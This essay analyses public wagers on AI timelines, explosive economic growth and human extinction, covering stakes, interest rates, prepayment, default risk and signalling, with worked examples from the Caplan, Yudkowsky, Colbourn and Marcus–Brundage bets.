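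Cowen wrote that if people rarely adjust their investments, as Caplan's evidence suggests, they must be nearly indifferent among a wide range of portfolios. A small bet leaves them within that range, so they can make it for the pleasure of expressing a view, much as they might cheer for a basketball team. He added that under Caplan's best-known theory, people become more rational as their personal stakes rise, so it is odd to look for their real beliefs in their smallest wagers. Cowen preferred to look at whom people marry, how much they spend and what they do with their time.

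### What stakes of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars reveal

Smith's trick doesn't seem to explain the AI bets. Barnett made two bets on explosive growth, one with Ted Sanders and one with Caplan. He took the yes side at 4:1 in both, so the second bet adds to the first instead of cancelling it.

Hedging also looks unlikely as a motive. Winning $500 in 2043 would do little to make up for missing a boom that might have doubled someone's income, and buying or selling shares would be a quicker way to insure against either outcome than a 20-year agreement with another blogger. Dourado pointed out in *Some points on betting* that people already have a large stake in their own success and cannot sell it. Someone who wanted to reduce that risk would bet against their own field, but Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, took the fast-growth side of the August 2026 growth bet.

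People can also use bets to hedge against disappointment. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of Smith's post recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes so that he would have some consolation if he had spent years studying something that didn't exist. Caplan's growth bet is a little like this, since he announced it under the line "I really hope I lose!"

Losing $2,000 would barely change how a professor lives, so risk aversion gives Caplan little reason to refuse a favorable bet. But a small stake does not change *m*, the value of a boom dollar, which depends on how rich the boom makes the bettor. Someone who values a boom dollar half as much as an ordinary dollar therefore has a break-even credence of 33 percent whether the stake is $5 or $50,000.

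Whether bettors make this correction is a question about psychology. Caplan's idea of mental accounts fits what Barnett did in 2022, when he accepted one of his benchmark bets expecting to lose it, because the odds were good enough. People reason this way when they consider a bet on its own. Cowen's view also fits the episode, because Barnett had not read the test questions and might have done so if more money had been at stake. A commenter on Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets* likewise doubted that a $1,000 bet from a highly paid academic could count as serious, when entrepreneurs risk everything they own.

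Caplan is probably right that a small bet is better evidence of a particular belief than a pension fund is, but Cowen is probably also right that the bettor may not have examined that belief carefully. For the growth bets, 20 percent remains a reasonable first guess at the probability that separates the two sides, though someone who bet no and took the value of money in an AI boom seriously could have a somewhat higher estimate.

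### Stakes in shares and in adjusted dollars

The bettors noticed that a boom might make cash stakes worthless. Bet On It gives the terms of both growth bets. If Barnett wins the first, Sanders will pay him the value by then of $4,000 invested in July 2023 in VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. If Barnett loses, he will pay Sanders the value by then of $1,000 in the same fund. The bet with Caplan uses $2,000 and $500 of the S&P 500, omits the first bet's alternative condition about energy consumption, and is cancelled if either man dies before it is settled. Caplan explained that if Barnett is right, $2,000 in ordinary money "will be a trivial sum in 2043".

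Paying in shares changes the odds if shares rise more in a boom than they would otherwise. Suppose the index at settlement is six times its 2023 level if there is a boom and three times that level if there isn't. Caplan would then pay $12,000 in a boom or receive $1,500 otherwise, so the odds in dollars would be 8:1 and the break-even credence would fall to 11 percent. If a dollar is worth half as much to him in a boom, the break-even credence returns to 20 percent. Paying in shares therefore exactly offsets the drop in the dollar's value to him only if the boom reduces that value by the same factor as it raises share prices.

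Nobody knows whether shares would do better in an AI boom than without one. A boom should raise profits, but it should also raise interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today. The largest gains could also go to companies outside the index. If shares did no better in a boom, Caplan's break-even would return to 33 percent.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, adjusts only for consumer prices. Karnofsky thinks AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Under the terms Caplan published, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, world output was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000.

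Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2 percent a year to reach four times its 2024 level in 20 years. At 3 percent, it would be only 1.8 times as high. Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost over every previous 20-year period in history.

The stakes imply a probability of 17 percent, but money would be worth very different amounts to Karnofsky in the two outcomes that pay him. If his consumption moved in line with world output and γ were 1, a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to him after output quadrupled and twice as much after it halved.

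| How Karnofsky might expect to win | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| Always through a boom | 44% |
| Always through a collapse | 9% |
| Equally likely through either | 15% |

Combining the two outcomes therefore brings the break-even close to the simple 17 percent, provided that Karnofsky can collect. Neither man owes any money if one of them dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is resolved, and a catastrophe that halves world output might well kill one of them. A backup judge would still name an official winner.

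Otherwise, Caplan is the judge. He has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as goods that autonomous AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes. If such output grew enormously while people got no richer, Karnofsky would win the $5,000, and it would be worth no less to him because his own wealth would not have grown.

### Why believers don't just borrow or trade

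Another of Cowen's objections to Caplan's faith in bets is to ask why Caplan doesn't own a successful hedge fund if he is so good at predicting the future. Econlib calls this Cowen's "nuclear option". The same question applies to anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon, since they could place far larger bets in financial markets than with Caplan.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would already have pushed up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and rates rise. Share prices are a poorer guide to investors' expectations, because growth may raise them while the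 risk of extinction lowers them.

In the simplest version, the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

where ρ measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and γ is the same number as before. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. A risk of extinction adds to ρ. The paper also presents data from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada in which higher long-term real rates tended to precede faster growth.

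When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online in January 2023, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They gave two possible explanations: transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating it. Anyone who believed the second could try to profit by borrowing at a low fixed rate or selling borrowed long-term bonds. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 3 to 4 percent, its price would fall by about 25 percent, and the seller could buy it back for less.

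Low interest rates rule out less than the 31 percent figure suggests, because that figure assumes investors are certain of a boom. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance of a boom so large that a dollar in 30 years will be practically worthless to them. They would pay 20 percent less for that future dollar, which raises the yearly return on a 30-year bond by only about three quarters of a percentage point. A 50 percent chance would add 2.3 points. Investors could therefore agree with the odds in Barnett's growth bets with little visible effect on bond yields.

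Halperin's own claim is consistent with this. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that market prices did not reflect strong confidence in 30 percent growth. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth.

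#### The trade that pays too late

Even someone confident in short timelines may not want to trade on them. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argued that such a bet ties up an investor's capital until it is no longer valuable to them, because by then they are either dead or too rich to care. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) A shrewd believer would spend more now instead. This is the boom-dollar problem again, with a much smaller *m*.

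The objection is strongest for an investor who must wait for the transformation to profit. Someone who sells bonds can also profit earlier, if other investors change their minds and rates rise while money is still useful. That makes the trade a bet on when other investors will change their minds, and a believer who is right about AI could still lose if those investors are slow to do so.

#### Whether a boom would raise rates at all

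The argument about interest rates also assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people in a boom, which might not be true. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If AI made it possible to buy things that no amount of money can buy today, people might save more to afford them, and rates would fall. Chow and his co-authors accept that new goods could break the link between growth and rates. Envy could also break it, because if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that enriches everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less.

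Unequal gains could even reverse the effect. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chen's displaced household helps explain why, since someone who expects to be poorer in a boom wants to save for it.

Bond market evidence so far does not fit the simple theory well. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns that bond buyers receive, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

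In the standard model, that drop would mean each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both would be strange reactions to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including unequal gains, extra saving by the rich, and the hope that AI will help the government pay its debts. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The data suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show how someone who expects an AI boom should trade.

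Rates rose sharply later in 2026, and analysts disagree about why. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expected faster growth, and thought inflation and government deficits mattered more. Robertson (2026) points to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. Such borrowing could raise rates even if nobody expected a boom.

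Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes high long-term yields to deficits rather than AI. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields barely moved, although they should have dropped if AI had been keeping them high. But one week is a small sample, and investors worried about data center permits may not have changed their expectations for growth in the 2040s.

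A bond trader who is right about AI can still lose money because of a budget deal. Barnett's bets avoid this problem because they depend only on whether output, or in one case energy use, jumps by 30 percent. As Tabarrok argued, a bet can supply an asset that markets lack, but these bets have supplied only a few thousand dollars of it.

Many believers have also committed far more than that in other ways. Halperin noted that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they expect another industrial revolution. By Cowen's standard, those are the bets that count. But it is hard to infer timelines from them, because an engineer who joins an AI company may earn a good salary whether explosive growth arrives in 2030, in 2060 or never.

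Borrowing would suit a believer who wants money before the transformation, but few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government or postpone repayment for 30 years. A believer who is wrong still has to repay the loan. An opponent willing to pay first, as Caplan did in his bet with Yudkowsky, can offer something closer to what the believer needs.

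## Bets on human extinction and other long-dated wagers

In an ordinary bet, with payment after the deadline, someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can only lose money, whatever the odds. They have to pay if they are wrong, and if they are right, both they and their opponent will be dead before they can collect.

Prepayment gets around this by having the optimist pay at the start. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime and pays back a larger sum if the world survives. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, called this an "uninsurance policy" in Econlib (2012), because the pessimist collects a premium and pays out only if things turn out fine. To an optimist who expects repayment, the bet looks like an ordinary investment.

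### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet as a loan

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet in January 2017. Caplan set out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface by then. At Yudkowsky's request, Caplan also announced that Yudkowsky would much prefer the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end.

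If the world survives, the bet is a loan repaid after 13 years at double its real value, a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent a year. Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real rates will stay below that level, since otherwise he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky.

Whether Yudkowsky gains depends on his credence in doom and on his discount rate, the yearly real return that would make him indifferent between having money now and having it later. If his credence is *p* and his discount rate is *r*, he gains when

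100 > (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³

so his break-even credence is 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2. At a discount rate of 2 percent, he needs a credence above about 35 percent. At 5 percent, he needs only about 6 percent, and at 5.5 percent or more, he would gain even if he thought extinction impossible.

Caplan's break-even follows the same formula with his own discount rate, so the two could bet without disagreeing about AI. Suppose both gave doom a 20 percent chance, but Caplan discounted the future at 2 percent a year and Yudkowsky at 5 percent. Caplan would expect to gain about $24 in today's money, and Yudkowsky about $15.

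An onlooker who doesn't know the discount rates can therefore learn very little from this bet. Yudkowsky had met this problem before, when he proposed a market in which people who expected a later apocalypse would pay people who expected an early one. Robin Hanson objected that the market's prices would mix beliefs about the apocalypse with everything else that sets interest rates. Yudkowsky then dropped the idea, according to a comment under a post by Fox in *Bets on an Extreme Future*.

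The bet depends on both whether and when extinction comes. Someone certain that AI would kill everyone in 2032 would expect to lose.

### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, has made several prepaid bets at much higher interest. The best documented is with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had given mostly to AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, put the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at one in ten million. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of causing doom.

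Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. That would double the money in 3.67 years, a return of about 21 percent a year.

In April 2026, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in exchange for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives until January 1, 2030. That is also a return of about 21 percent a year. Caplan considers it a much better deal than the 2017 bet because he doubles his money in under four years. He adds that pessimists should find their side more attractive too, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

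The table shows how likely the pessimist must think extinction is, before the deadline, to break even.

| Pessimist's discount rate | Caplan–Yudkowsky, 13 years | Grilo–Colbourn and Caplan–Colbourn, 3.7 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Any credence | 29% |
| 21% or more | Any credence | Any credence |

The discount rate matters less over a shorter period, so Colbourn's bets look like better evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's bet is, though Colbourn's hopes for his investments may weaken that evidence. At a discount rate between 2 and 5 percent, he would need a credence of at least 40 percent to gain from the bet, and in the discussion below Grilo's post, he put his chance of not having to repay at about 50 percent. But he also hoped that his investments, which included cryptocurrency and start-ups, would more than double by the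 deadline if the world survived. Someone who expects that has a discount rate above 21 percent and would gain from the bet at any credence.

### Cheaper ways to get the money

Pessimists can often borrow on better terms than a bet offers. Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader of Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 in four years, which is about 11 percent a year. He saw the market for such bets as just the market for four-year personal loans.

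Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but that rate might rise above 15 percent, and he could lose the collateral if the lending system failed. Grilo added that a cheap loan is no reason to refuse a good bet. A pessimist should take the cheap loans first, then bet once further loans cost as much as the bet.

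The same objection applies to a pessimist's own savings. If Colbourn's money earned 5 percent a year, giving PauseAI €10,000 of it would leave him about €12,000 poorer in January 2028, while the bet will leave him €20,000 poorer. If the world has ended by then, the two options are equivalent. So for someone with ordinary savings to spare, the bet is worse however likely they think doom is, and the break-even figures in the table apply only to someone who can't get money more cheaply. Colbourn's hope of doubling his investments makes his choice reasonable.

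Caplan has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But the essay *You can't really bet on doom* notes that people with a fatal diagnosis mostly keep to their usual spending, apart from medical costs. A commenter on the essay also defended saving, arguing that someone who sees a 95 percent chance that everything will vanish overnight should still plan for the other 5 percent, because plans matter only in that case.

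### Whether the pessimist will pay

Jones thought the real obstacle was that an optimist who wins has to collect from someone who expected never to pay. He suggested that a pessimist who takes $1 today might offer to repay $2 in 12 years with collateral, or $4 without it. If $2 is a fair return when repayment is certain, then $4 is fair when half of such borrowers default.

Sincere pessimists may be the worst borrowers. In *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion of Jones's proposal, one reader pointed out that a person who really expects the world to end will have spent everything by the predicted date, and that a sensible lender would foresee this. The optimist, who is the lender in such a bet, would therefore rather bet with someone who has doubts.

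Grilo calculated how much default risk he could accept by assuming that his €10,000 would otherwise earn 5 percent a year in shares and grow to about €12,000 over the period. He therefore needed to receive at least 60 percent of the promised €20,000 on average, and he expected 90 percent. Caplan's first bet left far less room for default, because at the same 5 percent return he would have needed to be 94 percent sure of collecting from Yudkowsky.

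The 2017 terms cover death but not unwillingness to pay. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided they inherit more than $200 from him.

Collateral could protect larger bets. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house if he lost. But he had heard that a contract using the house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. Escrow requires a third party whom both sides trust. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have to hold currency worth much more than the debt, in case prices crashed. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake, but he accepted that strangers might not take his word.

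Payment through charities made this easier. Grilo was used to donating several thousand dollars a year, and the bet felt to him like another large donation, so a default would hurt him less than an ordinary loss. He also thought Colbourn's altruistic motive made repayment more likely.

In March 2025, another donor, Bruce, gave $5,000 to PauseAI US under a similar arrangement. Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date. That return is also about 21 percent a year. They used a conditional gift deed, a legal promise to make a gift if a condition is met, and Bruce published a template for others to use. He thought doubts about enforceability were keeping people from making such agreements, though he didn't claim that the deed removed those doubts.

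### What the pessimist can do with the money

Prepayment helps a pessimist only if they can use the money before the extinction they predict. The 2017 bet gave Yudkowsky up to 13 years to spend $100, so the common complaint that pessimists get a short and mostly useless spending spree is unfair in that case. The complaint is stronger against a bet that lasts only a year or two.

A careful pessimist faces a worse problem, because they have to save what they may owe. To be sure of having €20,000 in January 2028, Colbourn would have needed to set aside about €16,700 at a 5 percent return. He would have received €10,000 but lost the use of €16,700 in the meantime. Several of Grilo's readers made this argument, crediting it to Yudkowsky, and concluded that Colbourn should donate the money he would otherwise set aside.

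Colbourn replied that he planned to hold about half his wealth for the long term anyway, because he saw about a 50 percent chance of surviving the next five years. He could keep this reserve invested. A commenter on Jones's proposal noted that a house can serve the same purpose, because its owner can borrow against it and still live in it. A pessimist could also plan to repay from later earnings, which requires no reserve but more trust from the optimist.

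Giving the money to a campaign answers the complaint about useless spending, because the donation might help prevent the disaster. Colbourn said a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. Someone who believes that and thinks the campaign worthwhile would accept the bet however likely they think extinction is. The charitable bet therefore makes more sense for the pessimist than the private one, but it reveals even less about the probability they give to extinction. Colbourn also said publicity was his main motive, which makes his bet weaker evidence still of that probability.

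### Betting on policies linked to survival

A pessimist could avoid these problems by betting on something that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers. Suppose they stake $100 to win $900 if Congress passes one by 2030. If it passes, they collect $900 with more years to spend it, and otherwise they lose $100 in a future they expect to be short. Nobody has to prepay, and the opponent doesn't need a view about extinction.

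At these odds, a pessimist who values a dollar equally whether or not the moratorium passes breaks even if they give it a 10 percent chance of passing. If a dollar is worth twice as much to them when the moratorium passes, they break even at about 5 percent.

However, it isn't clear that money would be worth more after a good policy. A pessimist who wants to spend it on reducing risk may need it more while the outcome is in doubt than after a policy has made everyone safe. The bet also ties up $100 that could have gone to the campaign for a moratorium, and it gives the other side a small reason to lobby against one. Above all, the bet depends on what Congress will do, so two people who agree completely about extinction could take opposite sides.

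### Long-dated bets without prepayment

Bettors who expect to survive can still have trouble settling a bet decades from now. Fox and Hanson bet on whether the artificial general intelligence that comes to dominate will be closely based on emulations of human brains. Hanson wins if it is. They will settle when non-biological intelligence controls more computing power than ordinary humans do. The loser will pay the value, at settlement, of $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 when they made the bet. They will cancel the bet if its terms no longer make much sense.

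Fox worried that in an extreme future the bettors or the currency might not exist in recognizable form. As an alternative, he considered bets on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. He also discussed Hanson's idea of a market in tickets to a survival shelter, where prices would rise with fear of a catastrophe. But a ticket is useful only if the shelter can withstand the disaster, the holder has time to get there, and the people at the door still honor it.

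### Besiroglu's chain of short contracts

In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to turn a distant question into a series of shorter bets. Two people bet on the question, and after five years each reports their current odds to an intermediary, who announces both at once. They can then settle the bet with a payment based on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds. If they don't, they repeat the process every five years until they settle or the answer is known.

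Suppose Grace bets Henry that explosive growth will occur by 2060, with a combined stake of $1,000 and an implied probability of 40 percent. Five years later, Grace reports a probability of 70 percent and Henry reports 30. The average is 50 percent, 10 points above the original 40, so in the simplest version Henry pays Grace 10 percent of $1,000, or $100.

Grace has an incentive to exaggerate, because if she reported 100 percent, the average would be 65 percent and she would collect $250. To discourage this, Besiroglu would require each bettor to accept follow-up bets at the odds they report, or at odds derived from them. If Grace reported 100 percent, Henry could then demand a new bet in which she could lose her whole stake and win nothing.

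The follow-up bets have to be large to keep Grace honest. Each percentage point she exaggerates raises the average by half a point, which is worth $5 to her, but costs her an average of 1 percent of the combined stake in the follow-up bet. So she loses money by exaggerating only if that stake is above $500, half the original stake.

Even then, the penalty works only if Grace expects the truth to decide the follow-up bet. If she can settle that one by reporting odds, she can exaggerate again. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises a similar concern about prediction markets that pay out on their own final prices, comparing them to a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications at its final prices because the replications took too long. Its forecasts were correct for 75 percent of the outcomes, but the traders had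 expected the real results to decide their payments, so this doesn't show that they would have been as accurate without that expectation.

A forecast from a better-informed outsider could replace the average. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays most forecasters according to how close they came to a later forecast by someone with more information. After each report, the market ends with some probability. In Besiroglu's chain, the later forecasts come from the two bettors themselves, who each profit by moving the average.

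Payments in the chain may also be weak evidence of who was right. The commenter MichaelStJules pointed out that one side may have bargained better at the start. If Grace had believed 70 percent and Henry 30 percent all along, she would still collect $100 after five years, only because the agreed 40 percent was closer to his view than to hers. Besiroglu replied that favorable odds bring higher expected returns in any bet. He suggested that onlookers give the most attention to large bets, which are less likely to be lopsided, and to bettors whose judgment they trust. MichaelStJules doubted that onlookers could tell which bets were lopsided when the bettors hide their credences.

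Another commenter, Dagon, questioned whether two people who each think the other irrational would move toward the truth in five years on a question nobody can test in that time. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament and its follow-up hardly converged, which supports this doubt. Dagon preferred to bet on events in the next few years that the two sides would predict differently.

MichaelStJules suggested a market that lets people cash out as the odds change, or a bet on how a public forecast such as Metaculus's will move. Either would pay a pessimist while money is still useful. But like selling bonds, either would be a bet on when other people change their minds.

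## Signalling and why the bets are public

Most of the bettors in these wagers announced them on blogs, forums or social media, though they could have bet privately. An audience gives forecasters a reason to bet besides the payout, and Greg Colbourn said publicity was his main motive for betting on extinction.

Readers want to know whether a forecaster believes their own forecast, but anyone can state a forecast without risking anything. A costly signal is an act that shows what someone believes because they would lose too much by doing it if they didn't believe it. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 explained how education can signal ability to employers who can't observe it directly.

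A signal is credible only if insincere senders would lose more than they gain by sending it. Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000. Earning it costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort, and a less able student, who has to work much harder, $150,000. Only able students will enroll, so employers can take the degree as proof of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful. If the degree raised pay by $200,000, both kinds of student would enroll, and employers could no longer use it to tell them apart.

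### What a bluff costs

Alex Tabarrok applies the same idea to forecasts when he calls a bet "a tax on bullshit". A yes bettor whose real credence *p* is below the implied probability π expects to lose (π − *p*)(*Y* + *N*), which is the tax, while a sincere bettor expects to gain.

The table shows the tax someone would pay for taking each of three positions in the growth bets without believing in it. The credences are invented, and nothing suggests that the real bettors are bluffing.

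| Position | Both stakes together | Bluffer's real credence in explosive growth | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's, against Caplan | $2,500 | 5% | $375 |
| MacAskill's, against Moll | $50,000 | 5% | $7,500 |
| Ho's, against Albanie and Cohen | $250,000 | 40% | $50,000 |

A writer might pay $375 for the readers a public bet attracts, but few would pay $50,000. Ho's bet is therefore much better evidence of sincerity than Barnett's, unless Ho is so rich that the loss wouldn't matter.

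Betting also fails to penalize some exaggerations. Someone who gives explosive growth a 25 percent chance but tells readers it is 90 percent can bet yes at odds that imply 20 percent and still expect a profit. The bet is evidence only that their credence is above 20 percent.

### Erdil's case for anonymous bets

Tabarrok's argument works only if losing money matters more to bettors than whatever else they get from the bet. Ege Erdil argued in *Should you announce your bets publicly?* that public bettors are often paying for attention or to show commitment to a cause, so their odds are a poor guide to what they believe. He described, without naming the bettors, four bets that made little sense as ways to earn money.

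In one public bet, somebody agreed to buy a bitcoin for $1 million in 90 days, and would profit if the price was higher than that by then. A bitcoin cost about $30,000 at the time, so a buyer who really expected the price to pass $1 million could have spent the same money on 33 bitcoins and made at least $32 million.

In one case, the two sides presented a seven-year loan at 15 percent annual interest as a bet on AI timelines. The borrower could have found a much cheaper loan elsewhere. The lender could have borrowed at ordinary rates and lent that money at 15 percent, so an observer could not infer the lender's view of AI from their accepting the deal.

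In the oddest of the four bets, a reader promised to pay an author if the author's book changed the reader's mind on an important issue, and the author promised to pay twice as much if it didn't. This gave the reader a financial reason to stay unconvinced, or at least to claim he was. Erdil thought the author was really paying to advertise the book to the reader's large audience.

The last example has the same subject and odds as Barnett's growth bets. Erdil's objection to those bets was mainly that money is worth less in a boom.

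Erdil recommended that bettors keep their terms private or hide their names, and use a trusted third party to judge the result if they need one. Stock exchanges already let people buy shares without announcing it. He warned that public betting could become a contest for status in which the public takes the richest bettor most seriously and bettors treat their losses as a "business expense".

His examples don't show that the bettors were insincere. Overpaying for a bitcoin by nearly $1 million shows that the buyer had a strong motive, but onlookers can't tell from the bet alone whether that motive was confidence in the price or a wish to be heard.

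### Reputation as the larger stake

One commenter on Erdil's post agreed that such bets are signals but saw nothing wrong with that. Friends often bet in front of each other because witnesses make it harder to avoid paying. The commenter added that people who bet on distant events get an immediate reward, since others start discussing the bet.

Bettors can also lose that audience's respect. Don Geddis, a reader of Econlib, wrote that in small bets between friends, "the social bragging rights are the real stakes". Barnett worried in 2022 that losing his benchmark bet would ruin his credibility, although only $500 was at stake in its even-odds version. If losing in public hurts more than losing the money, publicity deters bluffing, and Erdil's proposal would weaken that deterrent.

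Reputation also changes the odds at which a bet is worthwhile. Suppose someone betting yes stakes $500 to win $2,000, and that we can put a dollar value on everything else the bet brings them.

| What publicity adds | Yes bettor's break-even credence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Attention worth $300, win or lose | 8% |
| The same attention, plus $5,000 of reputation gained by winning or lost by losing | 42% |
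| The same attention, plus $5,000 of reputation gained by winning or $1,250 lost by losing | 17% |

In the third row, the audience treats the bet as a contest at even odds, so the bettor needs a credence close to 50 percent to break even. In the last row, the audience understands that the yes side was unlikely to win and blames a loser much less than it praises a winner, so the break-even credence falls most of the way back to 20 percent.

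Publicity can therefore make bettors more careful but also make their odds harder to interpret, as Erdil said. It may discourage bluffing less in bets that run for many years, because the bettor gets attention now and many people who saw the bet will have forgotten it by 2043.

A third party could publish the odds without the bettors' names, which would give the public a probability less distorted by signalling. But nobody could then use the outcomes of the bets to decide whose forecasts to trust next time.

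### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent skeptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They openly meant the bet as a contribution to public debate. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks it covers. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

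The judges will have the final word, so the right-hand column below is only a rough estimate.

| Task | Can AI do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Probably |
| Read a new mainstream novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Very likely |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, with no invented facts | Probably, if it can check its sources |
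| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably, if it can look up each case |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | It can write programs of that length; "bug-free" is harder to establish |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction books with little or no human involvement | Not established |
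| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Not established |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Arguable: AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, some with little human help |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Very likely |

Marcus drew the tasks from lists he had published earlier. He and Brundage left out anything that required a robot, partly because hardware progress is hard to predict. They agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

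Marcus and Brundage will jointly choose the judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. The judges will ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI can pass even if no company has attempted the task. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. For the mathematical task, an AI would have to convert all 20 test papers, drawn from different areas.

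Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks. If the judges reject AI's books and screenplays, AI must succeed at everything else, including the Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the result could then depend on whether the judges accept a mathematical proof as such a discovery.

#### What the odds reveal about each man

Brundage staked $20,000 of the $22,000 total, which implies a probability of about 91 percent. Even if he had considered the other seven tasks certain, he would have needed to give each of the three prize-caliber tasks about a 55 percent chance, treating them as independent, to reach that figure.

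Marcus could expect to profit on average as long as he thought Brundage less than 91 percent likely to win, so he could have put that chance at 80 percent and still taken the bet. In an update, the two men say that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and advise readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds".

Other forecasters thought the odds were far too generous to Marcus. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning. By that estimate, he would lose about $16,000 on average. An even-odds bet would have been safer for him, but it would have shown less confidence.

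Losing will cost less than these amounts, however, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 either way, and the winner will choose where all $22,000 goes. Suppose Brundage would have donated his $20,000 anyway and thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80 percent as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing the bet would then feel like losing $4,000, and winning, which would let him direct Marcus's $2,000, would feel like gaining $400.

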